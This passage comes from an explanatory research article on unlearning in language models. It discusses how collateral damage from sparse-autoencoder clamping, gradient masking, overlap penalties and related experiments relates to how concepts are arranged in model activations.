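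The best single predictor also varied by model. In Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, it was the size of a feature's direct effect on the scores for the next word. Even where geometry is a good predictor, Duan's measure predicts how many features will change, but a damage table has to show which ones. Closeness between dictionary features is therefore a reasonable guide to where to look for side effects, but it can't replace measuring them.

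### Is a "biology" feature only about biology?

Unlearning can test what a dictionary feature represents. If a feature represents biology, suppressing it should remove knowledge of biology and little else. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried this with questions about hazardous biology from the WMDP benchmark. To screen out lucky guesses, they used only questions the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

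One feature of Gemma 2B responded to text about evolution, mutations and selective pressure. In ordinary web text, it also responded to adaptation, survival and advantages, so its subject was already somewhat wider than biology. The model correctly answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats with a probability above 0.99. Setting the feature to zero whenever it was active made no noticeable difference. The answer began to change only when the feature was clamped to between −10 and −15. At about −20, the model chose a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99.

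Setting the feature to zero had no effect, which suggests that the model didn't need it to answer the question, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Clamping it to a negative value is a much larger change. If the activation is 10, setting it to −20 subtracts three times as much as setting it to zero. With the clamp, the model was confident in a wrong answer, which suggests that the clamp pushed it towards that answer rather than leaving it to guess.

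Farrell and colleagues then ran a control to separate the encoder's effect from the decoder's. They used the biology features to choose when to intervene, but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen features. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less of the hazardous knowledge and did more general damage, so the directions of the biology features mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked as well as those of the biology features. In that model, the features mainly detected biology questions, and almost any large change to the activations would spoil the answer.

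Clamping several features at once could remove more of the hazardous knowledge, but the side effects were at least as large as RMU's. At similar levels of unlearning in Gemma 2 2B, clamping harmed answers about subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, though it seemed to harm the prediction of ordinary web text less.

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) later reported better results in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. They chose features that were active on hazardous biology but rarely active on safe biology, and intervened only when the activations of these features passed a threshold.

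| Method | Hazardous biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamping biology features | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Clamping a refusal feature | 27.2% | 53.5% |

The last method lowered accuracy the most, to near the 25% expected from guessing. When any of ten biology features became active, it set a different feature, which an automatic labelling system had linked to refusal, to a large negative value. It didn't suppress any of the biology features themselves. The low score therefore shows that the biology features can detect such questions, but it isn't evidence that the model stores the answers along those features.

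These experiments also provide little evidence about what biology shares with other concepts, because an average over a few other subjects can't show whether the damage was to medicine, farming or chemistry. Khoriaty and colleagues warn that scores on subjects close to biology may make their method look better than it is, because they used safe biology text to select the features and RMU did not use such text. To test whether a feature is only about biology, a researcher would need a full row of a damage table, a row for random directions switched on by the same detector, and doses small enough to compare with ordinary removal.

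### When the evidence disagrees

Probes, sparse autoencoders and collateral damage measure different things, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the probe directions for "horse" and "donkey" are similar and the two concepts share sparse autoencoder features, but removing "horse" leaves "donkey" intact. The model may store the two concepts with some overlap, while its later layers read "donkey" along a direction that doesn't overlap with "horse". Before accepting this explanation, the researcher should check for self-repair and for a sparse autoencoder feature that was inactive on the test inputs. If neither is found, the overlap is probably real but has no effect on the behaviour tested.

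Mueller and colleagues found the opposite disagreement, where concepts look separate in the activations but change together. If the damage exceeds that of an equal-sized control and persists at small doses, the likely cause is that later layers combine the two concepts. A researcher can then say that the model uses them together, but not that it stores them together at the layer of the intervention. Measuring the geometry again a few layers later may show where the model combines them.

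If a probe separates two concepts and a dictionary doesn't, or the reverse, the first thing to check is whether the tools caused the difference. It is easy to retrain the probe on examples in which the concepts are uncorrelated, or to try a published dictionary of another width if one exists for the same layer. If the overlap between the concepts appears or disappears with these choices, it is poor evidence about the model, even if it matches the damage.

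For a more exact comparison, the researcher can use the model's own gradient in place of a probe. Let *g*ⱼ be the gradient of the score for concept *j*, which records how that score responds to a small change in each entry of the activation vector *h*. Duan uses the same kind of approximation to explain why side effects spread. Removing the direction *v* should change the score by about

−(*v*·*h*)(*g*ⱼ·*v*)

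This is the earlier ablation formula with *g*ⱼ as the readout. If it predicts the measured damage and the probe's direction doesn't, the probe was reading the concept along a different direction from the one the model uses. If neither predicts the damage, the change may be too large for a gradient to describe, as it probably was for some features in the truth experiment. The researcher can then remove only a tenth of the component along *v* and see whether the damage falls to about a tenth.

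## Checking the inference on models whose geometry is known or controlled

In a finished model, collateral damage can correlate with the geometry even if the geometry didn't cause it. For example, horses and donkeys appear in similar texts, which may give them similar activations and also cause a forget set about horses to include text about donkeys. Similarity and damage would then rise together across many pairs of concepts.

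A direct test requires changing how a model arranges its concepts, keeping the data and the intervention the same, and checking whether the damage changes. According to Wybitul and colleagues, earlier studies of entanglement kept the model fixed and varied the data or the unlearning method. Changing the model is harder because researchers can't directly set the overlap between two concepts.

### Training models with more and less overlap

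Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking, a training technique that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had developed in *Beyond Data Filtering* to make dangerous knowledge easy to delete. It reserves a small part of a network for one subject during training, and that part is set to zero afterwards. When Shilov, Cloud and colleagues deleted biology this way, the model needed 92 million tokens of further biology training to match an ordinary model on the subject. A model that had never seen articles on biology and related subjects needed the same amount, while a model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million. This suggests that little knowledge of biology remained outside the reserved part.

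Wybitul and colleagues followed the same design but left the reserved part in place. Their models have 254 million parameters in 16 layers. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. During masking, the training texts have different effects:

- Biology articles update only the reserved part.
- A random 10% of other articles pass through the network with the reserved part set to zero, which trains the rest to work without it.
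- The remaining 90% of other articles update the whole network as usual.

Six models were trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up about 3.7% of the text. Masking was on for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps.

To check that this had changed the geometry, they averaged the final-layer activations over each of 1,024 test passages and compared the cloud of points for biology with the cloud for unrelated subjects. One measure compared the spread within the clouds to the distance between them, and the other two measured how much the clouds differed as distributions. By all three measures, the clouds separated as masking increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. The six models are therefore closer to two groups of three than to an even scale.

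As a control, the researchers also compared subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, with the unrelated subjects. The masking was the same for both groups, so the separation between them should have stayed the same. It grew, but only a quarter to a third as much as the separation between biology and the unrelated subjects. The researchers suspect that unlabelled biology in the medicine and chemistry articles caused this growth.

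They then unlearned biology from every model with three methods. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, especially for words the model predicts confidently, while training on the unrelated subjects. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the unrelated subjects while pushing the weights away from their starting values, and uses no biology text. The third method is RMU. They ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds, and compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

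| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects without masking, relative to the heavily masked models | How well the trend held |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | The models formed the same two groups as in the geometry |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times | The standard errors overlapped |
| RMU | About 4 times | The 20% model did about as well as the heavily masked ones |

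The 20% model may be out of order because RMU did so little damage, about a hundredth as much as weight divergence, that small disturbances matter. The model itself may also be unusual. The five seeds repeat only the unlearning, not the original training, so they can't show how much two models trained in the same way would differ.

None of the methods protected medicine, chemistry or the other nearby subjects by training on them. Under weighted gradient ascent, the model without masking again lost about four times as much on these subjects as the heavily masked models. Yet masking had separated the nearby subjects from biology only about two-thirds as much as the unrelated subjects. The same reduction in damage can therefore accompany different changes in measured distance. Weight divergence gave the expected order, but with overlapping errors, and RMU gave no clear order.

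Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other things besides entanglement. For example, masking concentrates biology in a few weights and trains the rest of the network to work without them, which could reduce the damage however far apart the activations are. The models also started with different losses, so raising the loss by 0.4 may not remove the same share of each model's biology. A useful control would be to unlearn a subject that masking didn't single out, such as sport, from all six models. If the heavily masked models also suffered less collateral damage in that test, masking would have made them more robust in general.

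### Making features nearly perpendicular

Miller and colleagues changed the geometry more directly, by choosing the directions and making the model adapt to them. Averaged over all the features a researcher might change, the part of their bound on side effects that depends on the intervention is proportional to

*δ*²(*d* − 1)*μ*

where *δ* is the dose, *d* is the number of features and *μ* is their mean squared overlap. The rest of the bound covers errors that the overlaps cause even without an intervention.

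Their dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions. If all the features have length 1, Welch's bound keeps the total interference, (*d* − 1)*μ*, from falling below about 27, and random directions would give about 28. A penalty on overlap can therefore break up clusters of similar features, but it can't make the total interference small. The bound also assumes that the model reads each feature along the direction it was written on, so it doesn't cover damage from separate readouts.

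In their name-swapping experiment, they inserted each of four dictionaries halfway through the model, so that all information had to pass through it. They kept the dictionary's directions fixed while the rest of the model adapted. Swapping 12 men's names for one another in 30 arithmetic problems gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the heaviest penalty and 62.2% with none, and accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly.

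The share of new names measures only whether the swap worked. Two other measures come closer to measuring collateral damage. One is the share of the original answer's wording that survives in the same order. The other is the change in which dictionary features the model uses, where 0 means no change.

| Penalty on overlap | Wording kept | Change in features used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
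| Light | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| Medium | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| Heavy | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The heavy penalty gave the best result on both measures, but the light and medium penalties did worse than no penalty. Each increase in the penalty reduced the overlap, so if overlap alone controlled the side effects, they should have shrunk each time too. The heavily penalised model also used only about two-thirds as many features as the unpenalised model, so its features were less crowded as well as closer to perpendicular.

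Miller and colleagues also point out that the name in an arithmetic problem doesn't affect the answer. Correct arithmetic after a name swap therefore shows that the model still works, but only weakly tests for interference between concepts that depend on each other. A more demanding test would be to swap "twice" for "half" and check that only the relevant step changes.

### Networks with known contents

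Researchers can also study networks so simple that the stored concepts are visible in the weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks on lists of true-or-false variables. Each network had to detect whether at least one of several clauses was satisfied. A clause, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true", plays the role of a concept. After training, some neurons have large positive weights on all the variables of a clause, while others suppress false positives. One neuron can serve several clauses.

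The researchers tuned three unlearning methods so that a network no longer detected the target clause but still detected the others. The methods were gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. The task vector method trains a copy of the network to detect the target better, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original's weights. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on examples without the target.

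They used cosine distance to compare the weights for each clause before and after unlearning. Then they trained the unlearned networks only on the other clauses and checked whether the networks could again detect at least 80% of the target's cases.

| Method | Change in weights | Target returned, no shared variables | Target returned, shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 46% of runs | 83% of runs |
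| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 83% of runs | 100% of runs |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 0% of runs | 6% of runs |

All three methods aimed to remove the target clause and leave the others intact. Gradient ascent barely changed the weights, while distillation produced a different set. Part of that difference is trivial, because a network that starts from new random weights may store the same clause in different neurons. Kodama and colleagues chose settings that preserved the other clauses, so the lack of damage to those clauses doesn't show that they were separate from the target.

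The target's return is also a side effect, since the further training didn't include the target. It was more common when clauses shared variables, which supports the idea that changes spread through shared structure. But even without shared variables, it happened in nearly half of the gradient-ascent runs and most of the task-vector runs, so inferring shared variables from the target's return would often have been wrong. Shared neurons may explain these cases. In the task-vector experiments, the weights moved almost exactly along the line between their erased and original values, so the training seems to have reversed the erasure rather than disturbed the weights at random.

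A clean footprint can be just as misleading in language models. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) divided invented people into six groups, three to forget and three to keep, and let each group's personal details update only its own set of weights. They chose the sets at random, without overlap, from models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Existing unlearning methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. Even in this setup, separate weights don't guarantee separate geometry, because different weights can write to overlapping directions in the activations.

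*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) built a known geometry into the training data. The researchers arranged 2,048 entities around three rings, each in its own random order, and trained a small language model on facts about which entities were a few places apart. The model's activations also formed rings. The researchers then used ROME to give an entity the wrong neighbour. When the new neighbour was one place from the correct one, accuracy on a ring the edit was meant to leave unchanged fell by 2 points. It fell by 67 points when the new neighbour was two places away, and by about 75 when it was three or four places away. The distances between the entities' activations also changed more when the new neighbour was farther from the correct one.

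This experiment varies the edit, not the model's geometry, and a more distant answer may simply require a larger change to the weights. Nishi and colleagues say that it approximates an intervention on geometry and don't claim formal proof. Their results also show that damage can fail to reveal a known arrangement. The model had learned the three orders as independent, but when edits moved an answer by three places, accuracy fell by 77 points on the edited ring and by 75 and 76 on the other two. Measuring damage ring by ring would therefore not have revealed that independence. However, all three rings contain the same entities, so they aren't fully separate, and smaller edits scored entity by entity might reveal more.

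### Creating a link between two behaviours

Researchers can also create a link, rather than reduce an overlap, and test whether side effects reveal it. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 9B separately on three invented characters with two traits each, using 1,000 documents per character mixed with ordinary web text. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees, Quanquer studies quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity, and Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the model still showed almost none of these traits in its answers.

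The researchers then steered the model towards the first trait and asked questions that tested for the second. They repeated this on a model that had not seen the documents. In another version, they removed the steering vector's component along the second trait's direction. The table shows how often the second trait appeared.

| Character | Without the documents | With the documents | With the documents, overlap removed |
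|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| Quanquer | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Ducky | 0% | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is the highest result across all 32 layers and several doses, with ten answers for each combination of layer and dose. Choosing the highest exaggerates the typical effect, and a ten-point gap is a difference of one answer. But a search over layers and doses found no effect in the model without the documents, so the documents created the link.

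Hahm and colleagues conclude that overlap between the two directions can't fully explain the side effect. Another possible explanation is that later layers read a trait along a different direction from the one used to write it. Suppose the second trait's direction is (1, 0), but later layers read it along (0.6, 0.8). Steering with (0.8, 0.6) raises the reading by 0.96. Removing the overlap leaves (0, 0.6), which still raises it by 0.48. Alternatively, steering towards owls may lead later layers to activate a representation of Acaciawl, which then introduces the acacia trees. The side effect correctly indicated that the model had linked the two traits, but it didn't show how they were linked.

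Their experiments that used further fine-tuning instead of steering show how such a link can be misread. In one experiment, some documents paired trait A with trait B, and others paired B with C. Training the model to show A then made it show C in 64% to 100% of answers, although no document described A and C together. In a damage table, A and C would look directly linked.

Hahm and colleagues also trained the model in the reverse direction, to show the second trait. The first trait then appeared in 100% of answers for Acaciawl, 97% for Quanquer and none for Ducky. Neither of Ducky's traits is a more general version of the other, so a researcher who took its one-way effect as a sign of a hierarchy would be wrong. Hahm and colleagues suggest that Ducky's training answers, which discouraged friendships in an ordinary voice, may have taught the model not to talk like a duck.

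### From cause to evidence

The experiment by Wybitul and colleagues is the best evidence that geometry affects damage, although it can't isolate geometry completely. Inferring geometry from damage also requires knowing how often damage occurs without shared structure. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs of concepts share structure, and that removing one concept visibly damages the other in 80 of those pairs. If other causes, such as similar wording or a fragile test concept, produce damage in 10% of the remaining 900 pairs, only 80 of the 170 damaged pairs (47%) share structure. If controls cut that 10% to 1%, 80 of the 89 damaged pairs (90%) do. Damage is therefore much better evidence of shared structure in the second case, even though geometry affects damage equally strongly in both.

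The six Wikipedia models allow a small test of the reverse inference, in which a researcher who sees only the damage has to guess which three models are more entangled. With weighted gradient ascent, the researcher would classify all six correctly. With RMU, the 20% model would probably end up in the wrong group, and with weight divergence the errors overlap too much for a confident answer. Even this test is easier than interpreting a damage table, which compares different concepts, because the subject and the level of forgetting are the same in every model.

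Masking may also have created larger differences than those between ordinary models. In tests by Rinberg and colleagues, the damage curves of ordinary models hardly differed. Even when a researcher has ruled out other causes of the damage, much of the geometry remains undetermined. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added random directions at right angles to their steering vectors, 50 for each trait and model, the effect on the trait changed by an average of only 0.08 to 0.29 standard deviations.

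In a stronger test, researchers would infer how concepts are linked in a model without knowing how it was trained. One team would train several models on the same text, using masking to separate biology from chemistry in some and biology from geography in others. Another team would unlearn biology from each model, measure the damage to chemistry and geography, and try to identify which subjects had been separated. The first team should also include models trained without masking and models with the same number of weights reserved for randomly chosen articles. If the second team reported a separation in these controls, its method would be detecting something other than the arrangement of concepts.
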